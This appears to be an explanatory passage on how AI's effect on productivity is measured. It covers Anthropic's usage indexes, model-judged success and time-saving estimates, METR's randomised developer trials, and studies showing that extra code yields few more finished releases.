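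The same edition classified what each chat or Cowork conversation produced. It found an output in 93% of them, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). Explanations count as outputs, so the 93% shows little more than that Claude nearly always produced something. The categories are more useful when broken down by the purpose of the conversation. Work conversations produced a document or report 20% of the time, compared with only 6% for personal ones, so a study of benefits at work should examine whether those documents were any good.

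This was still the latest edition in mid-November, according to the date on Anthropic's Index page. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that Anthropic has since published a separate study of 207,049 research sessions.

### How a model judges success

In the Index, a Claude model reads each transcript and decides whether Claude completed the task. Anthropic tested questions of this kind by comparing the model's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, which staff were allowed to read because users had sent feedback in them. For the API, it used internal and synthetic examples. The model's answers matched the researcher's better when it was asked a simple question about success than when it was asked a detailed one. Anthropic calls the results directionally accurate, meaning that a higher score probably reflects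 more success, but the exact percentage may be wrong.

Programming offers better evidence, because the transcript of an agent's session may include test results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It excludes sessions that ran without a person, which are a substantial share of all activity. The study measures success in two ways. Judged success means that a model rated the session as successful based on its transcript. Verified success also requires at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matches the request, or the user confirming that the result is right.

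The two measures produce very different numbers. The table shows the results by the user's apparent knowledge of the task, adjusted for the type and value of the work and other factors.

| User's apparent expertise | At least partly successful, as judged | Verified success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 77% | 15% |
| Intermediate or higher | 91–92% | 28–33% |

The left column includes partial successes and the right one does not, which accounts for some of the gap. Unverified sessions may still have succeeded, because many useful tasks have no test to pass. Still, a reader who saw only the left column would think Claude Code nearly always works, when fewer than a third of sessions in most groups have hard evidence of full success.

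The difference between novices and experts is also less certain than it looks, because a model rates expertise and judges success from the same transcript. The expertise rating depends partly on what the user asks Claude to verify. A user who asks for tests will tend to look more expert, and the session is more likely to contain a passed test, so some of the association between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic measures them. Anthropic recognises a similar problem with managers, whose high rate of verified success may partly reflect a habit of confirming in writing that they got what they wanted.

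Neither measure covers what happens after the session, and Anthropic states that it cannot tell whether anyone used the code or discarded it.

Suppose the clerks in the housing office draft 100 letters with Claude in March, and the judge rates 60 as successful. In June they draft 200, and the judge rates 150 as successful. Use has doubled, and the success rate has risen from 60% to 75%. But the June drafts sound more helpful because they give a repair date that nobody has agreed with the heating engineer. The supervisor rewrites 20 of the 60 successful letters in March and 110 of the 150 in June, so 40 go out unchanged in both months. The rewriting happens outside the chat, so it doesn't appear in the transcripts. If the engineer still repairs the same number of boilers, the tenants are no better off, and the supervisor has spent more time rewriting letters.

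The judge can also miss benefits. If a clerk copies one good sentence from a poor draft and closes the window, the conversation counts as a failure even though it helped the clerk.

People who use agents may not know whether the output was good. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The study also found that the company produced more code per person and closed more sales per salesperson as agents spread. These measures of output come from outside the transcript, so they are more relevant than token counts, but the company makes the tool and its users are unusually skilled.

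### Why one company's figures do not match another's

Chatterji and colleagues report that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an early Anthropic study. These figures are not directly comparable, because the ChatGPT figure is a share of all messages, while the Claude figure leaves out conversations that clearly had nothing to do with an occupation. If every programming message on ChatGPT was for work, and work made up 27% of messages, programming would account for about 16% of work messages (4.2 ÷ 27), or about half of Claude's share. Chatterji and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the kinds of people who use each product.

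The companies' studies differ even on simple questions, such as how much use is for work. The table compares the ChatGPT study with the Claude.ai part of the January Index.

| | ChatGPT | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May 2024 to mid-2025 | One week in November 2025 |
| What receives a label | One message, read with up to ten before it | The whole conversation |
| Model that labels | Mainly GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
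| Treatment of coursework | Part of non-work | A separate category |
| Use other than for work | 73% in June 2025 | 35% personal and 19% coursework |

The Claude figure that matches ChatGPT's 73% is 54%. Using Claude's 35% instead would exaggerate the difference. The 19-point gap may reflect differences in users, dates or labels, and the published numbers are not enough to separate these effects.

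Other providers' studies cover different populations. Google's analysis of Gemini, described above, covers only conversations about images. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues note that Counts and colleagues (2026) used Microsoft Copilot data to examine how tasks differ between occupations and industries. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2026 study that matched similar tasks across two products from the AI search company Perplexity and found that the more autonomous product finished them faster. The study's design allows comparison between those two products, but not with Codex or Claude Code.

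A fair comparison between companies would need the same questions, dates and account types. It would also need the same model to apply the labels, since Anthropic has found that even two versions of Claude can classify the same material somewhat differently.

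## Can time savings be estimated from conversations or from what users say?

A transcript does not record how long the same work would have taken without AI. It is easy to have a model estimate that time from the conversation, or to ask the user for an estimate. Both methods usually produce large estimates of time saved, but in both the time without AI is a guess.

### How Claude estimates the time saved

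Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, used 100,000 conversations from personal Claude.ai accounts. Anthropic held the data and published the study. For each conversation, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional would need for the work, given the right skills, background information and tools. It also estimated how many minutes the user had spent on the work with Claude. The saving follows from the two times:

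share of time saved = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

If Claude estimates that a letter would take a clerk 30 minutes without AI and took six minutes in the chat, the estimated time saving is 1 − 6/30, or 80%.

The six minutes are an estimate too, which Claude bases on the number and complexity of the user's messages and on realistic reading and typing speeds. Claude is also instructed to include time spent on directly relevant work outside the chat, but the transcript doesn't record that work.

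Some of Claude's estimates were implausible, such as programming tasks that would take a person years. To limit their influence, Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to O*NET tasks, took the median for each task, and averaged the medians, weighted by how common each task was. The resulting estimates were that the tasks would take 1.4 hours on average without AI and that Claude saves about 80% of that time. The savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images, which experts already do quickly, to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

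The method of averaging probably matters a lot. Anthropic's January 2026 Index uses almost the same questions but reports plain averages of 3.1 hours without Claude and 15 minutes with it. The ratio of those averages implies a saving of 92%.

Randomised trials have mostly found smaller effects. Tamkin and McCrory list savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and cases where AI slowed people down. They suggest the results differ because the trials tested older models, or because their own method misses work people do after the conversation.

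### Do the estimates match real times?

Tamkin and McCrory tested whether Claude's time estimates depended on the wording of the question. Using 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share, they asked about an "employee with appropriate skills" in one version and a "skilled professional" in another. Estimates from different versions had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is the maximum. Claude's estimates were therefore consistent, but they could still be inaccurate, because a model that always doubled the true time would be just as consistent.

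A harder test used 1,000 tickets (short descriptions of programming jobs) from open-source software projects that had recorded the developers' own time estimates and the time each job actually took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given only the title and description of each ticket, while the developers knew the code. The rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44 for Claude's estimates and 0.50 for the developers'. Rank correlation compares only the order of two lists. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

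By this measure, Claude's estimates are almost as good as the developers', though neither are very good. The gap is wider when we correlate the logarithms of the times, which also takes account of how far apart the times are. That correlation is 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers, so Claude's estimates account for about 21% of the variation in the logged times and the developers' for about 45%.

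Neither correlation can show whether estimates are consistently too high. If Claude doubled every estimate of the time without AI, both correlations would stay the same, but a saving of 80% would become 90%. In the ticket test, Claude tended to overestimate times, although it underestimated long jobs while overestimating short ones.

Other researchers have found that models' time estimates can be wrong by a large factor. The research group Epoch AI had three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, estimate how long thousands of changes to a program would take an engineer without AI. The three sets of estimates ranked the changes in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. But for the typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest.

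METR (2026) compared estimates by OpenAI's GPT-5 with those of people for 34 coding sessions by METR staff. GPT-5's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and most were higher. One reason is that GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful when the user had given up without complaining.

The ticket test also covers only programming, and only the time tasks take without AI. Tamkin and McCrory had no measured times to check their estimates of how long users spent. METR could estimate this better because it had timestamps for its staff's messages. It counted every ten-minute window in which a person typed at least one message, counting each window once even if the person was directing several agents.

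### What an hour of checking does to the result

The most extreme example in Tamkin and McCrory's study is curriculum development. Claude estimated that such tasks would take 4.5 hours without AI and that users completed them in 11 minutes, a saving of 96%.

Suppose a teacher then spends an hour outside the chat checking the facts and removing experiments the school has no equipment for. The task now takes 71 minutes with AI, and the saving is 1 − 71/270, or 74%. The teacher still saves more than three hours, but the work is about four times as fast instead of 25 times. The saving shrinks further if Claude also overestimated how long the teacher would have needed alone.

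| Time without AI | Time with AI | Time saved | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 hours | 11 minutes | 96% | 24.5 times |
| 4.5 hours | 71 minutes | 74% | 3.8 times |
| 2 hours | 71 minutes | 41% | 1.7 times |
| 1 hour | 71 minutes | −18% | 0.8 times |

An hour of checking reduces the percentage saving much more on an ordinary task. A task with the study's average figures would take 84 minutes without AI and about 17 with it. An extra hour raises the time with AI to 77 minutes and cuts the saving from 80% to less than 10%. Few people would spend an hour checking a short email, but they might for a contract. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that they cannot account for this checking and that their figures may overstate the savings.

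### From faster tasks to national growth

Tamkin and McCrory went on to calculate what the savings would mean for the whole American economy. They used Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics for adding up many small efficiency gains. Each task counts in proportion to the wages that employers pay for it:

gain in labour productivity = sum over all tasks of [occupation's share of US wages × task's share of the occupation's time × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI)]

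Here ln is the natural logarithm. The wage shares come from government statistics, while Claude estimated how workers divide their time. It put writing and maintaining code at 23% of a programmer's time, for example. Tasks that did not appear in the conversations count as zero.

METR (2026) reduces the calculation to one line. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of American work, weighted by wages, and those tasks become five times as fast:

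0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.18

The total gain is roughly 18%. Spread over ten years, it adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which would double the average rate since 2019.

The figure assumes that within ten years everyone in the United States will use AI for every task in the sample, and that the models never improve. Tamkin and McCrory therefore present it as an exercise, not a forecast. Better models would raise the figure, and slow or uneven adoption would lower it.

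The logarithm also assumes that workers keep spending the same share of their time on a task after it gets faster, and that the extra output is worth having. In the housing office, drafting letters takes 20% of the week. If a tool halves drafting time for all the clerks, it frees 10% of their hours, enough for about 11% more of the same work. The formula gives a higher figure, 0.2 × ln(2) or about 14%, because it treats the clerks as still spending a fifth of their week on letters and writing twice as many. If the tenants needed only the original number, 14% is too high.

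In the January Index, Anthropic tested how much the 1.8 points depend on such choices. It multiplied each task's gain by Claude's success rate to allow for failures. It also varied how easily workers can replace slow tasks with fast ones. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still has to spend the same hours in the classroom, so classroom time becomes a bottleneck.

| Assumption | Added growth per year, in percentage points |
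|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Failed tasks bring no gain | 1.2 with Claude.ai data, 1.0 with API data |
| Slow tasks become bottlenecks | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Failures and bottlenecks together | 0.8 with Claude.ai data, 0.6 with API data |
| Workers shift easily to the faster tasks | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Original method, with rare tasks included | About 5 |

The cut to about 1.0 is a clear improvement, but the estimate still favors AI because it counts a failed task as a gain of zero. A clerk who spends 15 minutes on a useless draft and then writes the letter by hand has lost 15 minutes. The success rates also come from Claude's reading of the transcripts, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

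The last row of the table most undermines the original figure. The January sample was ten times as large, so it contained many more rare tasks, and Anthropic had to decide which to count. It counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations in a million, and explains in a footnote that it chose this cut-off because it reproduces the earlier 1.8. The agreement between the two studies therefore does not independently confirm that figure. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations gives about 5 points from the same data.

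METR believes the 1.8 is probably too high for a different reason. An O*NET task is a group of tasks, such as preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters" and other documents. The fivefold speed-up applies to the documents people bring to Claude, which are likely to be the ones it handles best. The formula applies it to all the others too, including the letter that depends on a phone call with the heating engineer.

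### Why working faster differs from producing more value

People also change what they do when some tasks start to take less time. METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, so they now write four documents and eight pull requests.

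The size of the gain depends on which day's work one uses for the comparison:

- The old work took eight hours and would now take six, so the engineer is 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33 times as fast.
- The new work takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, so the engineer is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 times as fast.
- The gain in value is somewhere between the two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, or by a factor of 1.41.

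The differences between the three figures grow as AI gets better. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the figures become 1.67, 3 and 2.24. Estimates from transcripts resemble the comparison based on new work, because they are estimates of how long the work people did with AI would have taken without it, so they tend to overstate the gain in value.

METR found many "Cadillac tasks" in its own transcripts, its term for work that people do only because AI has made it easy. Using Anthropic's ratio on 5,305 Claude Code sessions from January 2026, it estimated that seven members of its technical staff were between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the work they did with the agent. But when one of them reviewed eight pull requests, about half of the estimated time without AI was for work they would not otherwise have done. METR treats the range as a soft upper limit on how much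 more productive its staff had become. Programmers in METR (2026)'s later experiment also said they had begun to choose tasks that suit AI.

Workers' answers also suggest that time savings and output are separate. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) asked workers how much time AI saved them on a task and how much their output had changed. The correlation between the two answers was 0.008, practically zero, and it remained insignificant among workers who had saved time. Errors in both answers would weaken any real relationship, so this does not prove that saved time is worthless. But such surveys are not a safe basis for converting hours saved into extra output.

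### Asking about value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

METR asked about value in three ways because people find it hard to think about. It asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answered two months to the first question should answer one half to the third, but the answers did not match in this way. Respondents were apparently unsure how large the gain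 was.

The sample is also unusual. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been the most willing to finish a long survey. METR paid about 70% of the participants. It also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had exaggerated.

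METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew that programmers in METR's 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points. Knowing this may have made their answers more accurate or too cautious, and METR leans weakly towards more accurate.

Question wording matters in developers' internal surveys too. Anthropic's staff reported a 50% productivity boost in a company poll, and METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys are thinking of how much faster they do their current tasks. METR recommends asking about value instead, and asking managers or people who study productivity rather than the workers.

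### Anthropic's interviews and survey

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. They talked about AI in general, including other companies' products. Asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they hoped for, 81% said yes, though one good experience was enough for that answer.

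The interviews are more informative about the kinds of gain and loss people notice. Half of the respondents mentioned saving time, and 37% had already experienced it. About 18% mentioned what Anthropic calls illusory productivity, such as time lost to checking or employers expecting more, and nearly all of that 18% had seen it happen. A French freelance programmer said the balance between work and rest had not changed at all.

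Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) uses the same interviews to score productivity. Claude rated each person's change in productivity from 1 to 7, and the mean was 5.1, which Anthropic describes as "substantially more productive". But 1 means less productive, 2 means no change, and the other five levels are all for gains. 42% of respondents gave no clear indication of their productivity, because nobody had asked them about it directly. Another 3% reported no gain or a loss, which leaves about 55% who described a gain.

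Among those who mentioned effects on productivity, 48% described being able to do new things and 40% described doing things faster. New things, such as the music app one landscaper was building, have no earlier completion time to compare against, so the gain does not count as time saved.

The Economic Index Survey, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, asked users directly. Anthropic approached a random sample of Claude users and used its privacy-preserving system to link their answers to up to 20 of their sessions from mid-May to early June. Of about 9,700 respondents, 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in the scope of their work and 69% in quality. These percentages are shares of respondents and don't measure the size of the gains.

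Linking users' answers to their sessions allows some new comparisons. For example, people who handed over whole tasks more often were more likely to say AI had raised the market value of their skills, but no more likely to say they learned more with it. The sessions are still not enough to confirm that anyone worked faster or better.

These percentages describe committed users, because all the respondents used Claude and people who had found it useless had mostly left. The survey analysis also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, which removed more people who benefit little. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The interviews were also biased because the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns.

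### When rough estimates are useful

Estimates that are wrong by a constant factor can still show change over time. If a model estimates that every task takes twice as long as it does, a 50% rise in its estimates still corresponds to a 50% rise in actual task time. This works only if the same model, with the same instructions, makes the estimates for both periods.

Epoch AI examined 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It used its three models to estimate how long each contributor's accepted changes for a day would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2025, the estimate was 24 hours or more for 2% of the contributors' working days, which nobody could do by hand in a day. A year later, the share was 8.2%. Because the code is public, other researchers can repeat the analysis without OpenAI's permission.

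The trend is good evidence that these engineers were producing more code per day. Its exact size is less certain, because the 2% comes from only 101 working days and the true share could plausibly have been as high as 5.8%. The trend also depends on the threshold used. The share of days worth at least 12 hours started at 14.9%, fell to about 7%, and then rose to 25.1%. The extra code may also have been less valuable, so Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved.

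Surveys can track trends too, but only if researchers repeat them. METR's respondents put the value of their work with AI at 1.3 times its value without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. They gave all three answers in the same survey, so the 2025 figure relies on memory and the 2027 figure is a prediction. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would also show whether their predictions were accurate.

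METR considers its transcript method accurate enough to distinguish someone who works no faster than before from someone who works ten or a hundred times as fast, but not to distinguish a 20% gain from a 50% gain. It suggests applying the method to people in a randomised trial and comparing the estimates with the measured effect to learn how much to discount them.

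## Do programmers work faster, and does more software get finished?

In a randomised trial, participants do some of the work without AI, so researchers can measure how long that work takes instead of guessing. Programmers are convenient subjects because their work comes in separate tasks and the systems they use record most of what they do.

Early experiments found large gains. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, cite two in which AI assistance reduced the time spent coding, by 56% in a study by Peng and colleagues and by 21% in one by Paradis and colleagues. Peng's participants had to write a very basic web server that passed tests they could see. Programmers rarely get such well-defined tasks at work, and the models had probably seen many similar programs in training.

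Researchers who studied programmers on the job also found gains. AI users produced 14% to 51% more lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests, depending on the study. In field experiments by Cui and colleagues, AI autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, raised productivity by roughly 26%. But output counts can rise even if no more work gets done, because AI may write the same function in more lines and a programmer may split one change into several pull requests.

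### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR avoided this problem by choosing the tasks before deciding which ones the developers could use AI for. They recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they had to work without generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes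 a reviewer asked for.

The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. METR calculated the effect as follows:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes took 119. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but by chance the tasks where AI was allowed were slightly harder according to the developers' own forecasts, and METR corrected for this. The 19% is the effect of allowing AI rather than of using it, because developers did not use AI in about 16% of the recorded tasks where they could have.

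The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. Yet the developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. They misjudged AI's effect specifically, which is what most surveys of AI users ask about.

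### Why the developers were slower

The screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

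Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it did not help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project works. These explanations are tentative, because 246 tasks are too few to compare many subgroups reliably.

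Inexperience with the tool might explain the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. However, those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Longer practice could still have helped. The developers might also have used AI more than they normally would because they were in an experiment, but those who reported normal use were slowed down about as much as those who reported overuse.

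It is harder to rule out that the developers did more work with AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on tasks where they could use it. If some of those lines were tests or documentation that the projects needed, part of the extra time produced something useful. But developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against this.

The result is best treated as historical because models have improved so much since. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and that a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the 19% figure to future models, or to small new projects and unfamiliar code, where AI might already have saved a lot of time. But the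 gap between belief and measurement is still a useful warning, since it shows that experienced people can use a tool for months and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

### The follow-up that developers would not join

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents. It had 57 developers, of whom ten had taken part in the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) reports these estimates, alongside the one from the first trial:

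| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The minus signs mean tasks took less time with AI, though METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, says the second trial left the original developers' result essentially unchanged, but it had moved from 19% more time to 18% less. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

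METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because they leave out some developers and tasks. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

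Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take 5% less time, and the other two take 12 minutes each. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 15.6, a saving of 22%. If the programmer leaves the two quick tasks out of the trial because a coin flip might assign them to be done without AI, the trial measures a saving of 5%. The comparison is still fair, but only for the tasks in the trial.

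Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the measured average time without AI was too low, which again hides part of the time saved. Developers who used agents found it hard to report their hours because they often worked on something else while the agent was running. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

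TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's public data to see how much these gaps might matter. TFD estimates a time saving of 6% for the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of the tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, the estimated saving would be about 20%. TFD offers this as a rough illustration that deliberately leans towards large gains, not as a best guess. It could still be too low if the missing tasks were like the one that takes 20 hours by hand, because few tasks in the sample would resemble them.

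METR now thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its new estimates are probably too low. It bases this view mostly on conversations with participants and calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

### How a better trial might work

METR has proposed several other designs, each with its own weakness. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Developers would find it easier to put up with working without AI, but researchers would learn less about long projects.

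Researchers could also give everyone the same tasks, so that nobody could withhold any, but the tasks would then be unlike the developers' own work, as they were in the earliest experiments. They could instead assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to measure the effect equally well. METR also wants to use questionnaires and records of everyday work, like those in the previous section.

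*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports a more recent experiment with set tasks. Coding agents made people's first solution more accurate, and people preferred working with them. But people who used the agents understood the code less well, and the agents did not help them extend it accurately afterwards. A trial that stopped measuring at the first working version would show the improved accuracy but not the loss of understanding, which may slow work months later.

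### From written code to finished work

Even if AI makes programmers much faster, it may not lead to much more finished software, because colleagues still have to review the code. Suppose the housing office's programmer builds a web page where tenants can report a broken boiler. Tenants can use it only after a colleague approves the pull request and the office puts the page online.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed code through these steps at 718 firms, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing the work of engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, between January 2021 and March 2026. Because the firms adopted AI at different dates, Chen and Stratton could use staggered difference-in-differences. They studied assistants, which suggest code, separately from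 agents.

| Measure | Effect of adopting assistants | Effect of adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small increase, not significant | Small increase, not significant |

The last row counts tasks and projects that teams marked as finished in Jira, a program for tracking work. A task counts as finished once its code is in use. The result for agents rules out an increase in finished work of more than 12%, but doesn't establish that there was no change. At that upper limit, the percentage increase in finished work would be 40% of the increase in lines of code, and the most likely ratio is lower.

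Teams might have finished the same number of tasks while taking on bigger ones. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted length.

They attribute the low pass-through of agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviewers had more code to read. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code.

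The method works only if early adopters would otherwise have followed the same trends as the other firms. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because the time a firm needs for security checks, legal approval and pilots is largely unrelated to how fast it is growing. Firms that pay to have their engineers' work analysed may be unusual. Funding came from Schmidt Sciences, a Harvard programme and a fellowship from the payments company Stripe. Jellyfish checked the paper for confidential information but did not review its conclusions.

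The study also found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted agents. Its estimate for total staff rules out a fall of more than 2.9%, but its estimate for engineers is much less precise and allows for a fall of up to 13.8%.

### Code written and software released

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied confidential data on who used its tools, and the researchers identified Claude Code and Codex users from traces in public code. Two university centres helped fund the study.

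The table shows how much developers produced after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with what they would have produced without them.

| Stage | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These developers produced 17 times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases, which are finished versions of a program that people can install. Counting only lines would therefore overstate how much more productive they became.

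To estimate what developers would have done without AI, Demirer and colleagues matched each one with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Developers from the same period who seemed not to use AI would have been a poor comparison, because many of them may have used it privately. However, any other change between the two years could be mistaken for an effect of AI. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to two tools that do not involve AI and found very small effects.

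The large increases are also averages across developers, not increases in the total amount of code. Suppose one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110. Their average increase is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. AI had larger effects on less active developers, so the total number of commits probably grew by less than the table suggests.

The figure for releases leaves out everyone who released nothing in the 11 weeks before adopting the tool. Of about 17,300 Claude Code users in the analysis of commits, only 2,800 were in the analysis of releases. The 1.3 may miss some of the benefit because it excludes people who published their first program thanks to AI.

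### Why a large gain shrinks so quickly

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the work from the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing. If AI multiplies the work arriving from the previous stage by A, and people put in the same effort as before, then:

growth of the next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ (theta) measures how much the next stage depends on the previous one. If θ is 0.5, a 1% increase in code initially raises the next stage's output by 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. The researchers' results fit a σ of about 0.25, which means extra code can hardly make up for that shortage at all.

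With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. If we take θ = 0.5 as an example, the formula gives the following results:

| Work arriving from the previous stage | Growth of the next stage |
|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.21 times |
| 2.8 times as much | 1.24 times |
| Unlimited | 1.26 times |

Almost all of the possible gain comes from the first doubling of code, because after that the reviewers are so far behind that more code hardly matters. At σ = 1, where code and human effort substitute for each other more easily, 2.8 times as much code would raise the next stage's output by a factor of 1.67.

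The model keeps human effort at each stage fixed, but a firm could move people from writing code to reviewing it, or let AI do more of the reviewing. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a summary of the study from September 2026, reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve some of the bottlenecks. The results come from people who adopted tools by the end of 2025, so they do not cover the newest agents.

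Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less in Google's Play Store, and hardly at all on SourceForge, an older site for downloading programs. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Many of them may be poor, or users may need more time to discover them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out software that companies build for their own use, like the housing office's page.

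### How the two studies fit together

The studies disagree about how much AI increases code output. Chen and Stratton estimate that agents raise pull requests by 23%, while Demirer and colleagues put the effect of supervised agents alone at 65%. One reason is that Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of offering engineers the tool, including those who never open it, while Demirer and colleagues estimate the effect of using it. The GitHub developers studied by Demirer and colleagues also include hobbyists, who may have fewer colleagues to wait for.

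The two studies use different data, comparisons and definitions of finished work, but both find that much of the gain disappears before the software is finished. That agreement makes the general pattern more convincing than either study's percentages.

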